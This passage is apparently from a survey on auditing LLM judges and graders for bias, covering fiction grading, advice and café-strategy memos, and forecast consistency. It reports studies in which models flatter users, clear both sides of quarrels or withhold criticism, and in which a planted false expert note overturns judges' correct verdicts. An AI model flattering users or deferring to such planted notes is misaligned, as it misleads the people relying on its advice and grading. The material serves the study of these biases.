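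Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested judges in three languages with and without a reference answer. Without one, the judges tended to give credit for wrong answers. Adding a reference reversed up to 85% of their correct-or-incorrect decisions in some settings, and a sample of human judgments mostly supported the changes. *No Free Labels* (2025) reports that, without a reference, judges agreed well with experts only on questions the judges could answer correctly themselves.

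References seem to reduce self-preference too. In *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024), judges given the right answer showed no significant tendency to favour their own answers. Models that had answered a question wrongly still graded answers to it accurately once they had the reference. Before applying a finding about bias to writing, it may therefore help to check whether the bias disappears when the judge sees the solution. If it does, it probably depended on the judge's ability to solve the problem, and an auditor has little reason to expect it when the judge grades stories. If the bias remains, it more likely comes from a surface cue.

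Lee and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct reference answer with a wrong one and found that scores became unreliable when the reference conflicted with what the judge already believed. Even a judge that is given the correct answer may therefore fail to apply it if it conflicts with those beliefs.

A reference answer can make judges less accurate on writing. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) kept the judge the same and varied what it saw. A reference helped on questions with a single answer, but on news summaries, judges scored 0.565 with only the summary and 0.552 with a correct reference summary beside it. These scores average the share of faulty summaries that the judge flagged and the share of sound ones that it left alone, so guessing scores 0.5.

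Showing the judge the original news article worked much better, and a larger share of its complaints pointed at real errors. But adding the reference summary to the article removed 82% of that improvement, probably because good summaries can differ in what they include and the judge treated those differences as mistakes. The direction of this result is more certain than its size. Kumar and colleagues set numerical targets before their experiments, and the results met only 32 of the 81 they tested.

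A model essay would probably cause the same trouble. If the task is to discuss ambition in *Macbeth*, a judge given a model essay would be more likely to mark down arguments that the model essay doesn't make. The judge should have the play so that it can check quotations and events. It may not need the whole play, since the most relevant 11% of a source was enough to catch 98% of the errors caught with the full source, but nobody has tested this on literary essays.

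Most stories have neither a reference nor a source. In a trial of 12 judges on general requests, *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that scores given without a reference changed between runs and bunched near the top of the scale, because most responses look good when judged alone. These high scores resemble the leniency toward wrong answers, but an auditor can't correct them by subtracting a point from every score, because the direction of the error depends on the task, the judge and the scale. Rao and Callison-Burch's judges, for instance, were usually harsher than people.

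A panel of judges doesn't generally substitute for a reference. Rao and Callison-Burch took the middle verdict of three LLM judges, and it didn't beat the most accurate single judge on any of their seven sets of essays, dialogues and answers. The panel did worst on essays by English learners, where it trailed by 12.8 percentage points. Even the best single judge matched the human score exactly on only 29.8% of those essays, compared with 51.4% for a human rater. Comparing the panel with the best single judge favours the single judge, because the researchers chose it using the same items. The panel also trailed clearly on answers to chemistry questions, so the problem isn't limited to writing. The judges' shared errors limit a panel on either kind of task, and an auditor without labels doesn't know which single judge to use instead.

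### People and a judge read the same stories

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* shows how an auditor can study a bias in grading fiction without deciding which stories are best. The researchers took 100 stories by people from Reddit's WritingPrompts forum and 100 by five recent AI models. They collected 441 evaluations from 115 readers and had Llama 3.3 70B judge the same stories. They hid who had written each story from both the readers and the model.

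The gap is the average score of the AI stories minus that of the human stories, calculated separately for the human readers and the judge. If the judge's gap is larger, the judge favours AI stories relative to the readers. These are the gaps for five of the 11 qualities, each scored from 1 to 5.

| Quality | AI stories' lead, according to people | AI stories' lead, according to the judge |
|---|---|---|
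| Novelty | +0.15 | +0.70 |
| Fluency | +0.19 | +0.57 |
| Surprise | −0.13 | +0.13 |
| Elaboration | +0.37 | +0.14 |
| Overall creativity | +0.11 | +0.10 |

The judge's gap was larger on nine of the 11 qualities, but on overall creativity the two gaps were nearly the same. The judge's gap on creativity was statistically significant and the readers' was not, but only because the judge gave nearly every story the maximum score of 5, so its scores hardly varied. The judge may also prefer AI stories more than its gap shows, because it gave human stories an average of 4.90 and had almost no room to score AI stories higher.

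The researchers call the result self-preference, but Llama wrote none of the stories. A general preference for AI style, which is a surface cue, would fit better. A judge can have this preference and still respond to labels in the opposite way. Marioriyad and colleagues' judges preferred stories labelled as human, while Llama preferred AI-written stories when they had no labels. An auditor who tested only labels would get the direction of the style bias wrong.

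Some of the disagreement may come from translation. About 91% of the readers were native Italian speakers, and every story was available in Italian. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories, so readers who chose Italian were comparing AI prose with an AI's translation of human prose. The translation could have hidden differences that were obvious in the original English. The human and AI stories also answered different prompts, though this matters less when both graders score the same stories.

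The judge's ranking of the human stories agreed little with the readers'. Kendall's τ was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. Each story had only about 2.2 human ratings, so even a judge that ranked the stories by their true average scores would not reach a τ of 1. It would reach only about 0.5 if the readers agreed as loosely as Diederich, French and Carlton's, whose ratings had a correlation of 0.31. The result for creativity is poor even against 0.5, and the result for surprise is no better than chance.

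The preference reversed with a different judge and different stories. In *SAGE*, Wang and Zhou (2026) had GPT-5-mini grade 50 classic stories, 30 pulp stories and 20 AI stories for their treatment of culture, emotion and philosophy. The classics averaged 4.02, the pulp stories 3.85 and the AI stories 2.83. The AI stories came from open models, and the researchers deliberately included some weak ones, so the low scores may be fair. Together, the two studies give no reason to assume that every judge overrates AI fiction.

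Wang and Zhou graded each story again from its title and author alone. The overall average was 3.74 with only the text and 3.72 with only the title and author. They take this as evidence of robustness, but the judge could also have recognised famous stories from their text and graded their reputations both times. A better test would use new stories by unknown writers, which have no reputation for the judge to recall. This problem affects literature more than newly written maths problems, because the best-known examples of good fiction have been praised in print for a century.

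### How much of readers' preference fits into criteria

The audit methods described so far start from a written standard. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, measured how much such a standard could leave out. They collected 2.8 million texts from seven fields, along with 317 million real decisions about them, such as upvotes, prizes, published books and accepted papers. From these they built 42 tasks in which a model predicts which texts succeeded.

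For each task, two models learned from the same decisions. The first was given only each text's scores on a list of criteria. Some criteria were computer programs, such as a check that code runs, and others were written descriptions that an LLM judge applied, such as "rhythm holds". The second model was trained on the full texts, so it could also learn patterns that nobody had put into words. The difference between the two models' results estimates how much the criteria miss.

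The measure is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen successful text above an unsuccessful one, where guessing gives 0.5. The share of predictable preference that the criteria capture is

(criteria model's result − 0.5) ÷ (full model's result − 0.5)

For upvoted stories on WritingPrompts, the criteria model scored 0.665 and the full model 0.792. The share is therefore 0.165 ÷ 0.292, or 57%.

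Across whole fields, criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in code, mathematics, journalism and law, and 61–85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. Individual tasks varied more, from 74% to 92% in mathematics and from 72% to 92% in code. For Reddit upvotes on jokes, criteria captured about 85%, which was more than the researchers had expected.

These mathematics tasks are not checkable in the sense that most studies of judges use. One asks which answer the asker accepted. Checks of correctness barely predicted that, at 0.55 or less, while written criteria such as a brief and clear argument reached about 0.65. People's preferences about mathematics therefore depend on more than whether the proof is right. Results from problems with a single correct answer may not fully carry over even to grading proofs for elegance.

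The gap between the two models seems to depend on who does the choosing as well as on the field. It was 43% for crowd votes, but lists of the best stories compiled by editors or judges showed no gap. Across tasks, the gap tended to be larger when more people took part in each decision. The lack of a gap for expert lists doesn't prove that a checklist can capture an editor's taste. Expert selections were often the hardest decisions for any model to predict, so the full model may have learned little about them.

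#### What the criteria miss

In one comparison of 22 stories about a necromancer, the criteria model's top story was a scene between a master and an apprentice. About half of it was dialogue, and it had perfect scores for escalation and payoff and zero for voice. The full model's top story was a first-person account with no dialogue, zero for escalation and payoff, and a perfect score for voice. Each model ranked the other's top story about tenth. Over 7,236 AI-written stories, the criteria model generally ranked stories higher for escalation, payoff and dialogue, while the full model ranked them higher for rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice.

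Some of these qualities are easy to name. When two people examined texts that the full model rated much higher than the criteria model did, they pointed to clear writing, surprise endings and novelty. A critic could therefore argue that the problem lies in the LLM that applied the criteria. "Is this idea new?" is a good criterion, but a judge given only one story can't check how many others have used the idea, whereas the full model was trained on thousands of stories.

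Spangher and colleagues tried more criteria, better wording and stronger judges, and none of these closed the gap. But they found or generated the criteria automatically instead of having an expert write a checklist, and an experienced fiction editor might write a better one. The safest conclusion is that this kind of LLM judge, when using such a checklist, misses a substantial part of what a crowd of readers likes.

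Popularity is also an imperfect measure of quality. An early post can collect more votes than a better one posted later, and Spangher and colleagues cite experiments in which the same works did well or badly depending on what people saw others choose. They removed many features unrelated to quality, such as the time of posting, but acknowledge that their data sometimes reflect preference poorly. Citation counts, for instance, measure attention. The 43% is therefore a share of predictable popularity, some of which a magazine editor might want to ignore.

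#### Tests built on stated criteria

Suppose a magazine asks for stories with a strong plot, rising tension and a satisfying ending. A judge could pass the audit by lowering its score whenever someone removes the tension or spoils the ending, and ignoring all changes to layout and byline. But if it ranked stories as the criteria model did, it would place an upvoted story above a less popular one only about two-thirds of the time, compared with almost four-fifths for the full model.

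The judge graded correctly if those three criteria are all that counts. But if they were only an attempt to describe good fiction, the judge is biased, and no test derived from them will detect the bias.

Detailed rubrics, as a remedy, have the same limitation. Splitting a judgment into criteria can make a grader more consistent and easier to audit, and it loses little where the criteria capture nearly all of the shared preference. In fiction, the criteria may leave out the qualities that made readers choose one competent story over another. When the full model and the criteria model disagreed about stories on WritingPrompts, the full model picked the readers' favourite 1.5 times as often.

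The magazine's auditor can supplement the written tests with whole stories. Several of the magazine's readers or editors choose between pairs of unpublished stories without the checklist, and the judge then chooses between the same pairs. The most useful pairs are those on which nearly all the readers agree, because taste explains less of the judge's disagreement with them. If the judge passes the written tests but often rejects the readers' clear favourites, the auditor should ask the readers what they saw in those stories. Some of their reasons will become new criteria and tests. The magazine needs people to make the final choice where the reasons don't become tests.

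## Which findings carry over to advice and strategy

Readers can judge a story as soon as they finish it, but a café owner may need two years to find out whether opening a second branch was a good idea, and luck will affect the outcome. Advice also has to fit the client. A plan that suits an owner with savings could ruin one with debts, so a grader can't tell whether a memo is good without knowing the client's situation. Clients can also be poor judges of the advice they receive, because they may like being agreed with.

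In one respect, advice is easier to audit than fiction, because people can check parts of it.

### Grading the checkable parts separately

An auditor can split a café memo into parts and check each in its own way.

| Part of the memo | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Shops on the high street rent for about £4,000 a month | Look it up |
| Arithmetic | The branch breaks even at 3,000 coffees a month | Redo the sum |
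| The client's constraints | The plan costs less than the £60,000 the owner can borrow | Compare it with the owner's brief |
| Forecasts | The branch has a 70% chance of making a profit in its first year | Test for consistency now and compare with the outcome later |
| Judgment | Finding staff is a bigger worry than a rent rise | Ask people who know the trade |

Only the last row depends mainly on opinion. The auditor should report the rows separately, since an overall score can hide a fatal mistake in one of them.

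LLM graders can easily miss serious errors in health advice. HealthBench, a 2025 benchmark from OpenAI, uses an LLM grader to check answers to health questions against criteria written by doctors. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) planted one clinical error at a time, such as a wrong dose, in answers to questions from HealthBench and two similar benchmarks. Clinicians and medical students reviewed a sample of the errors and judged in 80.3% of their reviews that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. Yet on all three benchmarks, the most common result was an unchanged score. On HealthBench, the probability that the original answer scored higher than the altered copy was 0.599, counting ties as half, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

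The criteria were best at catching an error when they mentioned the fact it changed. Wrong doses were among the errors they missed most often, because nobody writing criteria can list every figure an answer might get wrong.

Farrow and colleagues then tried a separate fact check on 380 pairs that the criteria had scored equally. An AI system split each answer into claims and searched for evidence on each one. It listed the planted error as a claim in 88.7% of the pairs and found no support for 87.5% of the errors it listed, so it caught about 78% overall. But it also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers, and nobody established how many of those were real mistakes. A café auditor could use such a tool to find suspicious claims, but a person would have to check them.

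### How far experts agree about the rest

Most of what remains after these checks is judgment, and experts often disagree about it. In *GDPval* (2025), an OpenAI benchmark of professional work, experts compared unlabelled pieces of work from their own occupation, taking more than an hour per comparison on average. Two experts agreed 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with an expert 66% of the time. If guessing would give 50%, the experts were only 21 points better than guessing and the grader was 16 points better, so the 5-point gap between them is nearly a quarter of the experts' margin over guessing.

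*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) examined 29,511 cases in which at least two doctors had decided whether an answer met a criterion. The doctors disagreed in 22.5% of them. Disagreement was about as common when the medicine was uncertain (13.4%) as when there was no uncertainty (13.2%), but it rose to 28.0% when the question left out information or was ambiguous. Missing information explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, but an auditor can address it by giving every grader the client's full brief.

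HealthBench's grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with one another. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, found in a later check on 52 cases that graders agreed with doctors slightly less than doctors agreed with one another. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, graders scored 0.667–0.674 and doctors scored 0.728.

These figures don't conflict with Farrow and colleagues' results. A grader can apply every criterion as a doctor would and still give full marks to an answer that recommends a dangerous dose, if no criterion mentions the dose. Agreement with experts on each criterion therefore can't show that the criteria cover what matters.

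### Tests that change the client

The tests described so far change the memo, the request or the author. Tests of advice can also keep the memo the same and change the client. Most of the studies below tested models as advisers. An adviser is grading clients' conduct when it tells them whether they behaved well, but the same model might be less biased when it scores somebody else's memo.

#### The same quarrel from each side

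If two people quarrel and each asks the same adviser who was at fault, the adviser should not usually tell both that they were in the right. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested for this with 1,000 pairs of accounts based on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Each pair described one conflict from both sides, and the model could answer only that the writer was or was not at fault.

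DeepSeek's model cleared both sides in 82.3% of pairs through the programming interface, but in 43.0% on the public chat page. ChatGPT's rate, by contrast, was 24.2 points higher on the chat page. An auditor should therefore test the version that clients will use.

A model can fail this test without flattering anyone. Perhaps neither side did much wrong, or each account leaves out something important, and the model can't say so because only two answers are permitted. A model with the opposite fault, blaming everybody, would get a perfect score, so the auditor should also count the pairs in which the model blames both sides.

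To test a grader, the auditor can take a dispute between two partners, write two replies, "you were right" and "your partner had a point", and have the grader score both as answers to each partner. If "you were right" scores higher both times, the grader is probably rewarding agreement with whoever is asking.

#### The client's own story or a stranger's

Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, showed seven models the same Reddit posts in two ways. In one, the model commented on the actions of an unnamed narrator. In the other, the post was a message from the user. When a model criticised the narrator of a post, it withheld that criticism from the user in 27.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) to 46.3% (Llama 3.3 70B) of cases. The reverse was much rarer.

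Some of this gap may not be flattery, because the request about the narrator asked for an evaluation, while the user's message contained only the post. An audit that uses a café plan should ask the same question both times, such as "Is this plan sound?", and change only whether the plan is called "my plan" or "a café owner's plan".

#### The client's stated preference

The auditor can also reverse what the client hopes to hear. Suppose the judge scores two memos, one recommending that the owner open the new branch and one recommending that the owner wait. The judge scores each memo twice, once for an owner who is eager to open the branch and once for an owner who would rather not.

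| | Owner is keen to open | Owner would rather wait |
|---|---|---|
| Memo recommends opening | 7.4 | 6.8 |
| Memo recommends waiting | 6.5 | 7.3 |

The bonus for agreeing with the client is

[(7.4 − 6.8) + (7.3 − 6.5)] ÷ 2 = 0.7

The quality of each memo cancels out, and so does any general generosity toward keen or reluctant owners.

This test is valid only if the preference is for a particular answer. An owner saying "I'm excited about opening" shouldn't change what counts as sound advice, but "I can't sleep when I owe money" should, because it shows how much risk the owner can bear.

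Results from checkable tasks suggest that a judge could fail this test. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026), judges used tools to inspect and assess the work of AI agents. A one-sentence note falsely saying that an expert had already reached the opposite verdict overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. When the two Claude judges changed a correct verdict, they had usually found the right answer and then deferred to the expert. The effect was largest when the note named a domain expert as its source, so a café owner's hopes may have less influence. Countermeasures reduced the harm, but they also made the judges ignore some notes that would have corrected a mistake.

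#### Details that shouldn't matter

Finally, the auditor can change the client's name, gender or mood. Li and colleagues told the models that the user had recently been sad, lonely, happy or in some other mood. Most models then criticized the user even less often, especially when the user was lonely or distressed. The share of quarrel posts on which Gemini 2.5 Flash withheld criticism rose by 17 to 25 percentage points. The models often gave no verdict instead of openly taking the user's side.

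A good adviser may use a gentler tone with a distressed client, so the test should compare the verdicts and not the tone. Some measures don't separate the two. *ELEPHANT* (2025), the benchmark that Klem and Peters adapted, scores single replies for features such as acknowledging the user's feelings. *FIGS* (2026) found that deliberately cold replies passed those checks, although most of them failed FIGS's own check for appropriate support. Training a model on the ELEPHANT scores might therefore make its advice colder without making it more honest.

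### People give flattering advice high ratings

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how people rate flattery. In two of its three experiments, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, but they weren't told about that judgment. They then read a reply that either supported them or agreed with the Reddit users. In the third, participants discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done.

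In the three experiments, participants rated the quality of the flattering advice 0.64, 0.90 and 0.46 points higher on a seven-point scale. The flattering advice also made them more certain that they were right and less willing to make amends. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had read flattering advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

If Reddit's verdicts were sound, participants in the first two experiments preferred the worse advice. The third experiment had no such verdict, and it compared two extremes, a flattering chatbot and a disapproving one. According to the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, the disapproving chatbot was told to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Participants may have marked it down for harshness as much as they rewarded the other for flattery. Separating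 these effects would require a neutral adviser, but Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as agreement.

Cheng and colleagues also tested the effect of labeling a reply's author. Telling participants that a person rather than an AI had written the reply raised its quality rating by 0.64 points, although the words were the same.

A survey of 11 models found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) object that nearly all the human answers came from Reddit, where people like to argue. They instead set up live chats in which participants discussed how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity. The AI adviser, ChatGPT-5.5, affirmed the participant's plans in 87% of chats, compared with 47% for human advisers, so a large gap remained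 without Reddit.

Participants rated the AI's advice 0.89 standard deviations higher in quality than human advisers' advice. Flattery may not explain the difference, because the AI also gave more facts and reasons and wrote about 525 words per chat, compared with 65 from a human adviser.

Style can matter even when the substance is fixed. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) describes a useful design in which three versions of advice share their facts, figures, recommendation and main reasoning but differ in style. In a related experiment, *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), 47.4% of participants ranked the expert style first and 23.5% the AI style. The preference was about as strong when the advice had no source labels, so it came from the writing, not the labels.

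All this makes client satisfaction a poor check on a grader of advice. A grader that rewards flattery will agree with flattered clients, and the auditor will mistake that agreement for accuracy. A grader can also pick up this preference in training. *ELEPHANT* found that the human preference datasets developers use for training also tend to reward flattering replies. The café auditor should ask people who know the trade and have no stake in the answer whether the memo is sound. The owner can still judge whether it was clear and got the facts of the business right.

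### Outcomes as partial evidence

Results eventually arrive, but an auditor can learn little about the advice from a single result. Suppose new branches succeed 60% of the time after sound advice and 45% of the time after poor advice. If the auditor initially thinks a memo is equally likely to be sound or poor, a success raises the chance that it was sound to only 0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.45), or 57%. A failure lowers it to 42%.

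Many results together are more informative. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 60% and 45%, the auditor needs about 170 clients who received each kind of advice:

7.84 × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.55) ÷ 0.15² = 170

The comparison is fair only if clients are assigned to advisers at random. Otherwise, more cautious clients might choose the more cautious adviser, and their caution would affect the results. Clients may also ignore the advice.

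Maier and colleagues measured an immediate outcome, the amount participants donated. The average was £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, differences small enough to be due to chance. The AI's much higher ratings therefore came with no detectable change in behaviour. This doesn't show that its advice was bad, because there is no correct amount to donate. Maier and colleagues also cite Luettgau and others (2025), who found that people readily follow personal advice from AI but that doing so doesn't improve their well-being.

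Later effects can differ from first impressions. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Some discussed personal topics with a flattering AI, others with a neutral or challenging one, and a control group with no AI. People normally prefer to take problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the flattering group than in the neutral group. Ratings of single replies would not have revealed this difference, though the difference doesn't show which advice was sound.

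### Strategy and the consistency of forecasts

The evidence on graders of strategy is thin, and the most useful part concerns forecasts. Suppose an assistant gives the second branch a 70% chance of making a profit in its first year. In a separate request, it gives a 45% chance that the branch will not. The two should add up to 100%:

P(A) + P(not A) = 1

The two probabilities add up to 115%, so the auditor knows, without waiting a year, that at least one is wrong. An assistant that bought bets at its own prices would pay £1.15 for two tickets, exactly one of which pays out £1, so it would lose 15p whatever happened.

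Another check uses conditional probabilities:

P(A) × P(B, given A) = P(A and B)

If an assistant estimates a 60% chance that the landlord will agree to the lease and a 50% chance that the branch will then make a profit, its estimate for both happening should be 30%. An estimate of 40% would contradict the other two.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested whether such contradictions predict accuracy. They ran ten checks on forecasters built from eight models, using questions whose answers became known after the models' training. They measured each contradiction by the profit that somebody could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. For P(A) = *p* and P(not A) = *r*, it is

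−2 × log(√(*p*(1 − *r*)) + √((1 − *p*)*r*))

Forecasts of 50% that an event will happen and 60% that it won't add up to 110%, which gives an inconsistency score of about 0.01. Forecasts of 89% and 1% add up to 90%, which is also 10 points away from 100%, but they score about 0.06 because the same error counts more near certainty.

Paleka and colleagues then compared each forecaster's contradictions with its *Brier score*, the average squared difference between its forecasts and the outcomes (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). A positive correlation in the table means more consistent forecasters were more accurate.

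| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| P(A) × P(B, given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

This is a rare test of a label-free measure against real outcomes, and the result is encouraging for checks on conditional probabilities. The simplest check was unreliable, since on the news questions the forecasters that violated it more tended to be more accurate.

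Part of the correlation exists because better models are better at both tasks. The models' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test, correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the correlations for the ten checks combined. The conditional check correlated more strongly, but it was the best of ten on the forecasting-site questions, and the models are now old.

Making a forecaster more consistent did not reliably make it more accurate. A forecaster that answered 50% to every question would pass the first check, but its answers would be uninformative. Contradictions are therefore a good reason to distrust a strategist's numbers, while consistency is only weak evidence that they are accurate. The café auditor can check a judge the same way by asking separately for the chance that a plan will succeed and the chance that it will fail.

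Forecasts are only part of a strategy, and reviewing research papers is a rough parallel to judging the quality of the whole. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 review papers submitted to a leading AI conference. All three gave higher scores to accepted papers than to rejected ones. None separated the papers chosen for talks from those accepted only as posters, though human reviewers' scores did. That comparison favours the humans, because their scores helped decide which papers got talks. An LLM judging business plans might similarly weed out weak ones but be little help in choosing the best of several good ones.

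### Which biases carry over

In this table, "shown" means that a study measured the bias in advice. "Plausible" means that the bias appeared in a related task or depends on a cue that advice and strategy also contain. "Untested" means that results elsewhere are too mixed to support a prediction.

| Bias | Advice | Strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooking serious errors | Shown for health answers | Plausible |
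| Favouring advice that agrees with the client | Shown for people, plausible for LLM judges | Plausible |
| Deferring to an opinion in the request | Plausible, from checkable tasks | Plausible |
| Reacting to the author's label | Shown for people, plausible for LLM judges | Plausible, since labels shifted scores for research proposals |
| Reacting to order or wording | Plausible | Plausible |
| Reacting to length | Plausible, but the direction is uncertain | Plausible, but the direction is uncertain |
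| Favouring its own work | Untested, since results on other tasks vary by judge | Untested |
| Leniency when there is no reference answer | Untested, since the direction varies by task | Untested |

Even a bias marked "shown" may be larger or smaller on café memos, so the auditor still has to measure it there.
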